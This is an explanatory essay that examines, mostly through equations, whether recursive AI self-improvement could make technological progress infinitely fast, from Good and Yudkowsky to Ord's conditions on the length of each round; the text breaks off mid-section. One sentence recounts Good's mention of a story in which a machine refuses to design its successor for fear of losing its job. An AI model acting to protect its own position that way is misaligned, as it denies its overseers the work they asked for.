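# Self-improving machines and the idea of an infinite rate of technological progress

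## The argument that progress would become infinitely fast

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build better AI systems or computers, which then do the same work better. Researchers have speculated about it since at least the 1950s, mostly under the names "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity". The common expectation is that it would speed up technological progress a great deal. A stronger version uses simple arithmetic to conclude that progress would become infinitely fast, and by a date one could mark on a calendar. It goes like this:

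1. Machines can design computers.
2. Better machines design better computers than their predecessors did.
3. Faster machines finish the next design sooner.
4. Nothing stops the series.

In this argument, each improvement arrives after a shorter wait than the one before. If the waits shrink quickly enough, infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, so infinitely many improvements come before a fixed date.

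### Yudkowsky's four years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer now best known for his warnings about AI, put numbers to this argument in 1996. He started from the rule of thumb that computer speed doubles every two years. Human engineers do the work behind each doubling, and faster computers don't make their brains run faster. He then supposed that AI programs of human ability take over the engineers' jobs. Because these programs run on the computers they design, they think twice as fast once computer speed doubles, and they finish the next two years' worth of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months. Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list of technological optimists, quotes the conclusion: "Computer power goes to infinity four years after computer researchers reach human equivalence."

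The four years are the sum of a geometric series:

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 4

After *n* doublings the computers run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4/2ⁿ years remain until the end of year four. Some time remains for every *n*, so all the doublings happen before that date, and the computers exceed any finite speed before then. Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, reproduced a version of the passage that lists the intervals down to a month and a half and then skips to the word "Singularity". This version gives the date as 2021.

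As the intervals shrink, the tenth doubling takes about 34 hours, the twentieth two minutes, and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second. Within each interval, the programs do two years of work by their own clock, and someone or something also has to manufacture the new computer and move the programs onto it. By that same clock, the programs never reach the end, because infinitely many doublings at two years each take an infinite amount of time.

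Speed can keep doubling at ever shorter intervals without becoming infinite by any date. Suppose that the first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third two-thirds of a year, the fourth half a year, and in general the *n*th takes 2/*n* years. The total time eventually exceeds any number of years, because the harmonic series diverges. The machines would complete 82 doublings in the first ten years and more than 12,000 in the first twenty, but their speed would still be finite in every year. Yudkowsky's series has a finite sum because each wait is a constant fraction of the previous one. To get that constant fraction, he assumes that two years of thinking always produces exactly one more doubling and that nothing in the process except thinking takes time.

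Yudkowsky gave up those assumptions two years later, when the economist Robin Hanson challenged the passage. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a plausible scenario. He saw no justification for continuing the doubling time forever (he now put it at eighteen months), or for assuming that AIs would have exactly human abilities and keep exactly the human pace. He still thought the example useful as a "least-case argument", because it leaves out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence as opposed to speed. That part of the defence is weak, because a scenario that is too cautious about some things and far too generous about another is not a lower bound. His more modest point survives, which is that once technology can improve the minds that produce it, the rate of progress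 depends on how far progress has already gone, and past human experience becomes a poor guide to it.

Leitl objected at the time that computer performance was not even doubling every two years, since memory bandwidth was hardly rising and the field was close to saturation. This was premature, as computers kept getting much faster for many years. His distinction between a mathematical singularity and the technological one has held up better. He described the technological singularity as only a fuzzy mental picture of a change too great to predict.

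It is unclear how much a faster computer speeds up design while people still do the designing. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined limiting engineers at the chip maker Intel to computers of the kind available in 1998, and asked how much this would delay new chips. He did not claim to know, but thought it would be far from accurate to say that progress would slow to its 1998 pace. If he is right, design speed depends only weakly on computer speed when the engineers are human. It depends strongly on computer speed only when the designers themselves run on the hardware, so the halving series cannot begin before machines do essentially all of the work.

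### Four kinds of growth

Writers on this subject use "accelerating" and "exponential" for several different curves, most of which never reach infinity. The *rate* of progress is the amount gained per unit of time. The *growth rate* is that amount divided by the present level, so a gain of 5 a year is a growth rate of 5% when the level is 100 and 50% when it is 10. The *doubling time* is how long the level takes to double.

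The table shows four quantities that start at 1 and reach 2 in year two. Each could measure any *capability*, meaning whatever grows in a given model. In Yudkowsky's example, the capability is computer speed.

| Year (*t*) | Linear: 1 + *t*/2 | Exponential: 2^(*t*/2) | Super-exponential but always finite: 2^(*t*²/4) | Singular: 4/(4 − *t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
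| 3 | 2.5 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 4 |
| 3.75 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 11.4 | 16 |
| 3.99 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 15.8 | 400 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 16 | no value |
| 8 | 5 | 16 | 65,536 | no value |

In linear growth, the level rises by a constant amount each year, here half a unit. The percentage growth rate falls as the level rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

Exponential growth has a constant percentage growth rate and therefore a constant doubling time, here two years. Its absolute rate of increase rises without limit, which is why people describe exponential progress as getting faster and faster. But both the level and the absolute rate are finite at every date, however distant.

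Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential curve. In the table's example, the growth rate rises steadily and the doubling time shrinks towards zero, but the value remains finite in every year.

Singular growth is the extreme kind of super-exponential growth, in which the quantity passes every finite level before a fixed date, called the *blow-up date*. In the table, the blow-up date is year four, and the curve passes through each of Yudkowsky's doublings. This curve is an example of *hyperbolic* growth, the kind of singular growth in which the level varies as a negative power of the time left before the blow-up date. The curve's doubling time is always half the time left. After the blow-up date, the formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless as computer speeds, so the model gives no prediction there.

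Most of the difference between the last two columns appears very late. In year three, the curve that never becomes infinite is still higher than the one that does. Someone who saw only the levels up to that point, and didn't know the formulas, would have little reason to guess correctly which curve becomes infinite.

### Where the idea came from

The word "singularity" entered the subject through *John von Neumann*, an obituary by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about technology and human life changing ever faster, as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity" after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers often quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but it is Ulam's summary of their conversation. It gives no date or mechanism and does not mention machines that design machines. In mathematics, an essential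 singularity is a point near which a function behaves so wildly that it has no limit, finite or infinite, so the term does not describe a curve that rises to infinity. It is unclear whether either man had the technical sense in mind.

The idea of a self-improving machine comes from I. J. Good, a British statistician. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one. He thought an "explosion" would clearly follow, and machines would take over all the problems of science and technology. His famous statement of the idea came six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one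 of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

This gives the first two premises of the infinity argument, that machines can design computers and that better machines design better ones. Good recognized that a machine might refuse to design its successor for fear of losing its job, as one does in a science fiction story he mentions, but he answered that it could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He gave no timetable, however, and his argument does not require each generation to arrive sooner than the last or to be better by any particular amount. If successive machines improved by 1%, then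 0.5%, then 0.25%, and so on, each would be better than the one before, but their total improvement would never reach 2.1%.

Three years before his 1965 paper, Good (1962) forecast an "explosive" development in science in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, and defined the word in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He imagined medicine making giant strides every month. A large but finite speed-up would fit both descriptions. The essay also considers a ceiling on machine intelligence that would leave machines useful for storing and searching information but uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Good bet against such a ceiling, but this does not imply that he thought machine intelligence had no ceiling at all. An editor of the volume added a note that some scientific problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for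 a very long time. Good's boldest language in the 1965 paper is about the explosion's consequences. He thought the explosion would more likely than not begin within the twentieth century, and wrote that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way".

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, clearly stated the premise that faster machines would design their successors sooner. In *The Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected technology to create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. Progress would then be much more rapid, and he saw no reason why it would not include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the earlier jump from evolution to human thought. Natural selection can test an idea only by trying it out in the world, while people can run through possibilities in their heads thousands of times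 faster, and he expected machines to bring a similar speedup over people.

Shorter and shorter time scales are as compatible with the curve in the table that stays finite, and with the 2/*n* series, as they are with the singular curve. Vinge's phrase was "an exponential runaway", which, read literally, never becomes infinite. Vinge (2005) later explained, in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics, where it means a place where some regularity is lost, and "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". In the same talk he said that a "hard takeoff", the abrupt version of the transition, might last less than 100 hours, which is very fast but still finite.

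Vinge also had doubts about two of the other premises. He wrote in 1993 that if nobody automates design work, growth in hardware performance will level off and the runaway will never start. He also distinguished a faster mind from a better one, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at high speed, would produce any human insight. Yudkowsky's halving series concerns only speed. If Vinge is right, machines could become enormously fast and we could still infer little from the series about how intelligent they become.

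### What people have meant by "singularity"

By the late 1990s, the word "singularity" covered claims that could be true or false independently of one another. To get them examined properly, Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. The Extropians list then held an open debate, during which Yudkowsky rejected his own series as a literal scenario.

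The philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the commentators, divided the idea into three claims. *Verticality* means that at some point technological development becomes extremely fast. *Superintelligence* means that people will create artificial intelligence far beyond the human level. *Unpredictability* means that beyond some point in time we can foresee essentially nothing. Bostrom thought that Vinge believed all three, but he doubted that unpredictability would hold even if the other two did. He reasoned that if we build the superintelligent machines, we may be able to influence what they value, which would tell us a good deal about what they will do with the world.

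Only verticality is about speed, and extremely fast progress is not infinitely fast. Progress that looks vertical on a graph scaled in centuries can look like a steep slope on one scaled in days. Superintelligence does not require an infinite rate of progress, or even acceleration. If machine ability kept rising in a straight line, it would eventually pass the human level.

Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, sorted the literature more finely and found nine meanings:

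- accelerating change
- technology that improves itself
- an intelligence explosion
- the emergence of superintelligence
- a horizon beyond which prediction fails
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation
- a crisis brought on by growing complexity
- the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down
- infinite progress, in which the rate of progress in some domain goes to infinity in finite time

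Several of these definitions of the singularity conflict. If it is an inflexion point, progress slows down afterwards, which is incompatible with progress becoming infinite. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Sandberg lists under accelerating change, holds that the growth rate of technology itself grows exponentially. Technology would then grow faster than exponentially, but it would not become infinite at any finite date.

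Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, find infinite progress plausible. The one possible exception he could think of is the physicist Frank Tipler's theory that the universe will collapse and store an infinite amount of information at its final moment. Even in that theory, the infinity comes from the physics of the collapse, and the inhabitants would never experience reaching it. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume that the whole subject depends on a mathematical infinity, which they can then dismiss as unphysical. That objection works against the literal conclusion of the halving series, but not against Good's explosion or Vinge's hundred hours, which do not depend on an infinity.

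Sandberg nonetheless thinks equations with a blow-up date are worth studying. A model can describe growth well for a long time and break down only near the end, when some factor it leaves out begins to matter, and he thinks it is a mistake to expect such an abstract model to hold for all time. The blow-up date would then mark roughly where some change of regime must happen. How useful that is depends on when the model breaks down. If Yudkowsky's series stops after three doublings, computers end up eight times as fast. If it stops after thirty, they are a billion times as fast. The time taken is almost the same in both cases, so the sum to four years cannot settle which is more likely. That requires an account of what drives each round of improvement and what might slow it, which Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, had begun to develop in equations in 1985.

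## Equations for machines that speed up their own design

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, supposed that engineers had built a machine about as capable as a human scientist. He asked what would happen if people kept buying more of these machines and set them to work on computer science. His model includes a budget and human researchers, both missing from Yudkowsky's halving series, which came eleven years later and begins only when machines do all the design work.

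### Solomonoff's research community

The model has two changing quantities. The size of the computer science community, *c*, counts humans and machines together, as a multiple of the human community. The computing power that a dollar buys is *x*. Both equal 1 at the start, and they change as follows:

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

People spend money on machines at a constant rate *R*, so the community grows by whatever that money buys at current prices. With *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community. The growth rate of computing power per dollar, *x*, is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set the constant of proportionality, *A*, to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173 a year, so that humans alone would double *x* every four years.

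To combine the equations, note that dx/dt = Acx, and that *x* is (dc/dt)/R. So dx/dt = (A/R)·c·dc/dt, which integrates to x = 1 + A(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this back into dc/dt = Rx gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once *c* is large, the squared term dominates. A community twice as large then grows four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's series. For any positive *R*, *c* becomes infinite at a finite date. If *R* is zero, nobody buys machines, *c* stays at 1, and computing gets cheaper at the old pace.

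| Spending rate *R* | Blow-up date in Solomonoff's paper | By direct integration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Solomonoff's dates are slightly late, but the error is negligible. The budget has surprisingly little effect on the wait. Cutting the budget a hundredfold makes the wait less than five times as long, and cutting it another tenfold extends the wait only to about 34 years. Computing gets exponentially cheaper even while humans do nearly all the work, so a buyer with little money mostly has to wait for prices to fall.

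Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to 100 million dollars by 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on corresponds to *R* = 0.1, which puts the blow-up date around 2036 if someone has worked out how to build the machines by 2025.

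He did not believe in the infinity, and warned that infinities like this in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. He said the critical assumption was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. He wrote that infinity was "a bit high", but that the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years.

That is less cautious than it sounds. In his model, *c* reaches 100 only six weeks before the blow-up date, after the price of computing has fallen about 8,700-fold in the last eleven years and a thousandfold in the forty before that. Together these falls come to nearly seven orders of magnitude, while Solomonoff thought that the technologies then in sight could deliver "several more orders of magnitude". Growing the community tenfold is much easier, because it requires only an 87-fold fall or so after the first forty years,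 which the model reaches more than a year before the blow-up date.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes Solomonoff's model as the same halving series that Yudkowsky used. But in Solomonoff's equations, doubling the community takes two doublings of computing power per dollar. Late in the process, each doubling of computing power per dollar therefore takes about 71% as long as the last, instead of 50%, though the total time is still finite.

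### Moravec looks for the threshold

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec left out the budget and looked for the simplest equations that still have a blow-up date. He wrote *W* for the world's knowledge and *V* for computer speed and memory. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer power by the same factor, so V = exp(W) once he had scaled the constants away.

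If humans work unassisted and add knowledge at a steady pace, dW/dt = 1 and V = exp(t), which is ordinary exponential progress. If computers do all the work, dW/dt = V and V = −1/t, with time running from negative values up to a blow-up date at zero. Moravec thought it most realistic to add the two contributions together, so that dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

This also blows up at time zero, but for most of its history it looks like an ordinary exponential. Suppose that humans alone would double computer power every two years. The machines' share of the work then also doubles every two years, and it reaches one half two years before the blow-up. Ten years before the blow-up, machines do 3% of the work and computers improve only about 3% faster than they would without the machines' help, a difference few people would notice.

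Moravec soon decided that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". A better sorting algorithm and a better circuit multiply each other's benefits, but a lot of new knowledge makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may itself take more computing. He tried weaker assumptions and found that knowledge still became infinite in a finite time with V = exp(√W), and even with V = W². The square would hold if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. With steady human work included, the solution for V = W² is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he assumed V = W.

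He could not solve the cases between *W* and *W*² in 1999. Four years later he could. In Moravec (2003), *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, he wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and started *x* at 1:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with the solution x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

The blow-up occurs at t = *n*. An exponent of 2 (*n* = 1) gives a blow-up after one unit of time, 1.1 (*n* = 10) after ten units, and 1.01 (*n* = 100) after a hundred. As *n* grows, the formula approaches the exponential e^t and the blow-up date moves later without limit. Every exponent above 1 produces a blow-up, although Moravec had expected that exponents just above 1 would not.

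### The feedback exponent

With *A* now standing for capability, all these power laws have the form

dA/dt = kA^p

The *feedback exponent*, *p*, measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on existing capability. Raising capability by 1% raises the rate of progress by about *p*%. The exponent is 2 when each improvement multiplies existing capability, which contributes one factor of *A*, and better machines work proportionally faster, which contributes another. It is 2 for Yudkowsky's series and for computer power in Moravec's machines-only case. In Solomonoff's model, the exponent approaches 2 for the research community and 1.5 for computing power per dollar.

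If *g* is the growth rate at the start, and *p* is above 1, the solution is

A(t) = A₀ · [1 − (p − 1)gt]^(−1/(p−1))

*A* becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 1/((p − 1)g). The next table uses a starting level of 1 and a starting growth rate of 30% a year, compounded continuously.

| Feedback exponent *p* | Level after 1 year | Level after 3 years | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|
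| 1 | 1.35 | 2.46 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.36 | 2.57 | 33.3 years |
| 1.5 | 1.38 | 3.31 | 6.7 years |
| 2 | 1.43 | 10 | 3.3 years |

After a year, the highest and lowest levels differ by only 6%. After three years, the curve for 1.1 is still within 5% of the exponential, although it becomes infinite thirty years later and the exponential never does.

A low exponent delays the blow-up date, but more of the growth happens well before that date. Halfway to the blow-up, capability has only doubled if *p* is 2, but it has grown 1,024-fold if *p* is 1.1. In the slower case, a thousandfold improvement therefore takes about 17 years, while the blow-up takes 33.

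### Kurzweil's objection

Kurzweil thought that exponents above 1 were implausible precisely because they lead to infinity. Ord reports that Kurzweil, in a 2003 exchange with Moravec and Vinge, preferred

dA/dt = kA log A

and found it hard to explain how anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". With *k* = 1, the solution is a double exponential, A₀^(e^t), which stays finite.

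This equation could arise if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution grows with the logarithm of *A*, because they learn a little from one another's work. Their combined contribution is then *A* log *A*. Kurzweil and Ord both justify the equation in roughly this way, and Kurzweil thought he could already see double-exponential growth in the long-run data.

His appeal to a finite world is a much weaker argument. A double exponential has no blow-up date, but it soon reaches levels that no finite world could supply. Moravec's version, dx/dt = kx(1 + log x), starting from 1 with initial growth of 30% a year, passes 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, after about 17 years. By then the power law with exponent 1.1, which does have a blow-up date, has reached only about 1,600. So if a finite world rules out the power law near its blow-up date, it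 rules out the double exponential sooner.

Moravec also found that small changes to the equation can bring the blow-up date back. Squaring the factor (1 + log *x*) gives the solution exp(*t*/(1 − *t*)), which is infinite at *t* = 1. Multiplying by a further, nested logarithm instead gives a triple exponential with no blow-up date, but raising that last factor to any power above 1 brings the date back. He wondered whether an endless string of such factors would give a function "infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". It doesn't give a usable function, because the factors approach 1 so slowly that their product is infinite for every *x* above 1.

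Growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in finite time, but only in a narrow range of cases. Economists regard an exponent of exactly 1 as an unlikely coincidence, and A log A looks even less likely. Ord replies that this impression comes from assuming a power law, and that anyone who gives A log A some probability should not dismiss it. He concedes that growth could easily leave this range if ideas get even slightly harder to find or researchers get slightly in each other's way.

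### A general test for a blow-up date

Ord gives a test that covers all of these equations. Suppose that the rate of progress depends only on the present level, so that dA/dt = f(A). Near a level *A*, gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

A blow-up date exists if and only if f(A) is positive at every level from A₀ upwards and the integral is finite, in which case the integral equals the blow-up date. If f(A) falls to zero at some level, growth stops there.

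With an exponent of 2, each doubling of A takes half as long as the previous one, and with 1.1 it takes 93% as long. In both cases the times form a geometric series with a finite sum. With A log A, the time for the *n*th doubling shrinks only about as fast as 1/*n*, so the times add up like the harmonic series, whose sum is infinite.

Growth can become infinite in finite time without being hyperbolic. If f(A) is A(log A)², capability grows faster than any hyperbola, but less of the growth comes at the very end. If f(A) is e^A, almost all of it comes at the very end. Starting from zero, with time in years, the second curve becomes infinite after exactly one year but is only at about 17 one second earlier. Knowledge (*W*) behaves this way in Moravec's machines-only case, rising by only 21 units while computers become a billion times faster. We can therefore infer very little from a blow-up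 date alone about how high the curve will be shortly before it.

### Why measurements cannot settle the matter

Measurements can't establish whether a blow-up will occur, because the integral runs to infinity and measurements stop at some finite level. For example, researchers might track a system from level 1 to level 1,000 and find that it followed dA/dt = 0.3A² perfectly for all 3.33 years. If the same law continues, the system blows up 1.2 days later. If f(A) instead becomes proportional to *A* from level 1,000 onwards, the records up to that level are identical, but growth becomes exponential with a doubling time of 20 hours and never blows up. Likewise, a quantity that has grown at a steady 30% a year for decades can have a blow-up date if stronger feedback sets in at a higher level.

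Rising growth rates also do not show whether growth will become infinite in a finite time. In Ord's example, growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after fits exp(0.05t²), with *t* in months, a super-exponential curve that stays finite at all times.

Researchers could try to measure the exponent directly by checking how much the rate of progress rises when capability rises by 1%. For A log A, this local exponent is 1 + 1/ln A, which is above 1 at every level where the equation gives growth and equals 1.1 at a level of about 22,000. Researchers who measured 1.1 there could not tell whether the exponent would stay at 1.1, which would lead to a blow-up, or keep falling towards 1 as it does for A log A, which never blows up.

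Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for a blow-up, and one below 1 as limited evidence against it. He argues that measurements over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up without a reason to expect a particular form of f(A). Knowing whether the exponent is rising or falling helps.

Ordinary measurement error makes this worse near the threshold, because the date depends on *p* − 1, and a small error in *p* is proportionally much larger in *p* − 1. With growth of 30% a year, an estimate of *p* = 1.05, give or take 0.1, covers everything from a blow-up in 22 years to none at all.

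### Adding resistance

The first comment on Vinge in Hanson's 1998 discussion addressed the infinity by saying that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". *Singularity*, a message to the Extropians list, attributes the comment to Gregory Benford, a physicist and science fiction writer, who added that there are always such terms.

Resistance prevents the blow-up only if it catches up with the growth term at some level of A. Without resistance, the equation dA/dt = 0.3A², starting at A = 1, blows up after 3.3 years. Subtracting 0.2A cancels two-thirds of the growth at the start, but the squared term soon outgrows it and the blow-up comes after 5.5 years. Subtracting 0.1A² instead cuts the growth rate by a third at every level of A, which delays the blow-up but doesn't prevent it.

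Ord borrows a term from population growth. Subtracting a term that is tiny at first but grows as the square of the population turns exponential growth into an S-shaped *logistic* curve. For faster growth, he suggests subtracting f(A)²/K, where *K* is a large constant, or more generally any term that starts near zero and equals f(A) at some higher level of capability. Capability levels off at that level.

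For a worked case, replace 0.3A² with

dA/dt = 0.3A² · (1 − A/1,000,000)

At the start, the resistance cancels a millionth of the growth, and at level 1,000 it cancels a thousandth. The system reaches 1,000 about twelve minutes later than it would without resistance. It passes half a million about 21 minutes after the original blow-up date and levels off at a million.

Benford's remark is mathematically correct if the resistive term is of the right kind, but we can't infer from it how large the change will be. In this example, the resistive term removes the infinity but still allows a millionfold improvement in little more than three years. With a ceiling of 10 instead of 1,000,000, it would allow a tenfold improvement. Early measurements probably couldn't distinguish a ceiling of a million from no ceiling, so the argument has to be about what the resistance is and at what level it begins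 to matter.

Resistance could also limit the speed of progress. Ord points out that a limit on the absolute rate of progress would turn the curve into a straight line, and a limit on the relative growth rate would turn it into an exponential. In both cases capability can keep rising forever without becoming infinite at a finite date.

### Two later models

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, modeled AI progress in two stages. AI's capability, A, grows exponentially while it is below that of its human engineers. When AI matches them, it takes over their job, and growth switches to dA/dt = kA². Kendiukhov measured A by processor performance, assumed that it doubles every 18 months, and took the human brain to be a hundred times as powerful as the computers of 2019. Under these assumptions, AI matches the brain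 after about ten years, and A becomes infinite 2.2 years later.

Kendiukhov offered this as an illustration and a lower bound, since hardware equal to a brain does not guarantee equal intelligence. He stressed that the date depends little on the size of the gap, because catching up takes only five more years if the gap is ten times larger. The date depends much more on the exponent, which he chose. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the second stage takes nearly 22 years, and the total rises from 12 years to about 32.

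The date is less useful than his observation that decades of exponential progress under human engineers are almost no evidence about the exponent that will apply when machines replace them. While humans do the engineering, their ability stays constant, so any law relating the engineer's ability to the speed of progress can match the observed growth with a suitable choice of *k*. He suggested watching for a gradual transition, in which AI speeds up the work before it fully takes over.

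Kendiukhov also added random fluctuations proportional to A². In one set of simulations, some runs blew up after 26, 85 or 180 periods, and others did not blow up within 200. Without the fluctuations, the equation blows up after 20 periods from a starting level of 1, although he gives the figure as 25. He concluded that large enough fluctuations can prevent the blow-up.

His equation implies the stronger result that *A* never becomes infinite, however weak the noise is. For *A* to become infinite, 1/A has to fall to zero. In the convention he uses for random terms, due to the mathematician Kiyosi Itô, the noise pushes 1/A away from zero, and the push grows without limit as 1/A shrinks, so 1/A never gets there. The simulated explosions must therefore be very high peaks or artefacts of finite time steps. In the main alternative convention, named after Ruslan Stratonovich, there is no such push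 and 1/A does reach zero. Whether noise prevents a blow-up here depends on which convention is used, and the paper has no data that could justify one over the other.

In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) try to make the integral test usable by people who run data centres. They combine it with limits on electrical power, memory and bandwidth, and propose estimating the feedback exponent from a rolling window of benchmark results, though they analyse no data.

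A fixed power supply limits how much computing a system can do, but not how much capability it gains from each computation. If more capable systems gain sufficiently more from the same computation, the equations still have a blow-up date under a constant power budget. The theorem on ceilings therefore rules out a blow-up only if it also assumes that this gain rises slowly enough with capability for the integral to diverge.

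By the paper's formula, the proposed test would need about 620 independent measurements to tell an exponent of 1.1 from 1, and about 25 to tell 1.5 from 1. Both figures assume the usual statistical error rates and that the noise in the logarithm of the rate is as large as the spread in the logarithm of capability. The test would show only whether the exponent is above 1, which is also true of A log A.

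The mathematics also contains errors. One of the upper bounds that Jafari and colleagues give for the blow-up date is negative. In one case study, they conclude that capability stays finite when the exponent is at most 1, but the resources they assume grow fast enough to drive it to infinity anyway. The standard scale on which they propose to measure capability also has a maximum, which a system reaches when it makes only unavoidable errors, so capability on that scale cannot become infinite whatever the exponent.

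Jafari and colleagues begin with separate rounds of improvement and turn them into a smooth curve by letting the time between rounds shrink to zero. Solomonoff, Moravec and Kendiukhov use smooth curves from the start. This simplification matters because Ord shows that if every round takes at least some fixed minimum time, no amount of improvement per round can produce a blow-up date.

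## How long each round of improvement takes

A new chip design doesn't speed anything up until a factory has made the chips, and a better training method doesn't make AI more capable until someone has trained a system with it. Improvement therefore comes in rounds, and the designers keep working at their old speed until each round ends. In the smooth equations, by contrast, every tiny gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one.

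Smooth equations can describe a process that moves in steps if the steps are short. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The feedback gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap, and people often don't notice the steps. Rounds of AI improvement can last months or years, which is long enough to change the result.

The next table uses dA/dt = 0.3A² again. Under this equation, capability starts at 1 and becomes infinite after 3.3 years. In the last two columns, capability stays constant during each round and rises only at the end, by the amount the equation gives for capability at the start of the round.

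| Year | Continuous improvement | Monthly rounds | Yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 10 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 | no value | about 470 billion | 5.1 |
| 5 | no value | a number with about 41,000 digits | 13 |

Neither of the last two columns ever becomes infinite, because only finitely many rounds of a fixed length fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. But monthly rounds delay the explosion by only a few months, after which the numbers are, for practical purposes, as absurd as infinity. Yearly rounds delay it by several years, and capability then reaches 485,000 in year eight.

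### When infinitely many rounds fit before a date

Rounds can also get shorter as the work proceeds. Ord writes Aₙ for the level of capability after *n* rounds and Tₙ for the *generation time*, which is how long the *n*th round takes. He proves that growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum.
- The gains in capability from successive rounds have an infinite sum.

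If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds end before any given date, and because each gain is finite, the total gain by that date is finite too. If the gains have a finite sum, capability never exceeds the starting level plus that sum, even after infinitely many rounds. If the generation times have a finite sum and the gains have an infinite one, every round ends before a fixed date, and capability passes every finite level before then.

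Ord calls the condition on generation times the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time. Yudkowsky's halving series satisfies both conditions. The two are independent, so enormous gains cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord illustrates this with two examples, given here with time in years and a starting level of 1.

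In the first example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability by 2^A, where A is the capability at the start of the round. Capability goes from 1 to 2, then to 8, then to 2,048. The fourth round ends after two years and one month, with capability at about 10⁶²⁰. Yet capability never becomes infinite in a finite time, because the lengths of the rounds form the harmonic series, which has no finite sum.

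In the second example, the *n*th round takes 1/*n*^1.01 years and adds 1/*n* to capability. The gains shrink each round, but their sum is infinite, while all the rounds together take about 100.6 years. Capability therefore becomes infinite after about 100.6 years.

One year before the blow-up date, the second system has completed about 10²⁰⁰ rounds, but its capability is only about 460. One second before, it is about 2,200. Apart from a short period at the beginning, the first system is far ahead at every moment anyone could observe. We can use the theorem to determine which growth is singular, but not to judge which would change the world more. Ord makes a similar point with a less extreme example. If AI simply made research ten times as fast, without further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress, which he thinks could already be dangerous.

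For infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, the length of round *n* needs to shrink only slightly faster than 1/*n*, with the same borderline cases as the blow-up integral for smooth equations. A smooth equation doesn't distinguish between larger gains per round and shorter rounds. When the rounds are modeled separately, progress can become infinite at a finite date only if the rounds get shorter.

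### Doubling time can mislead

The *doubling time* combines how long a round takes with how much it achieves:

Dₙ = Tₙ / log₂(Aₙ/Aₙ₋₁)

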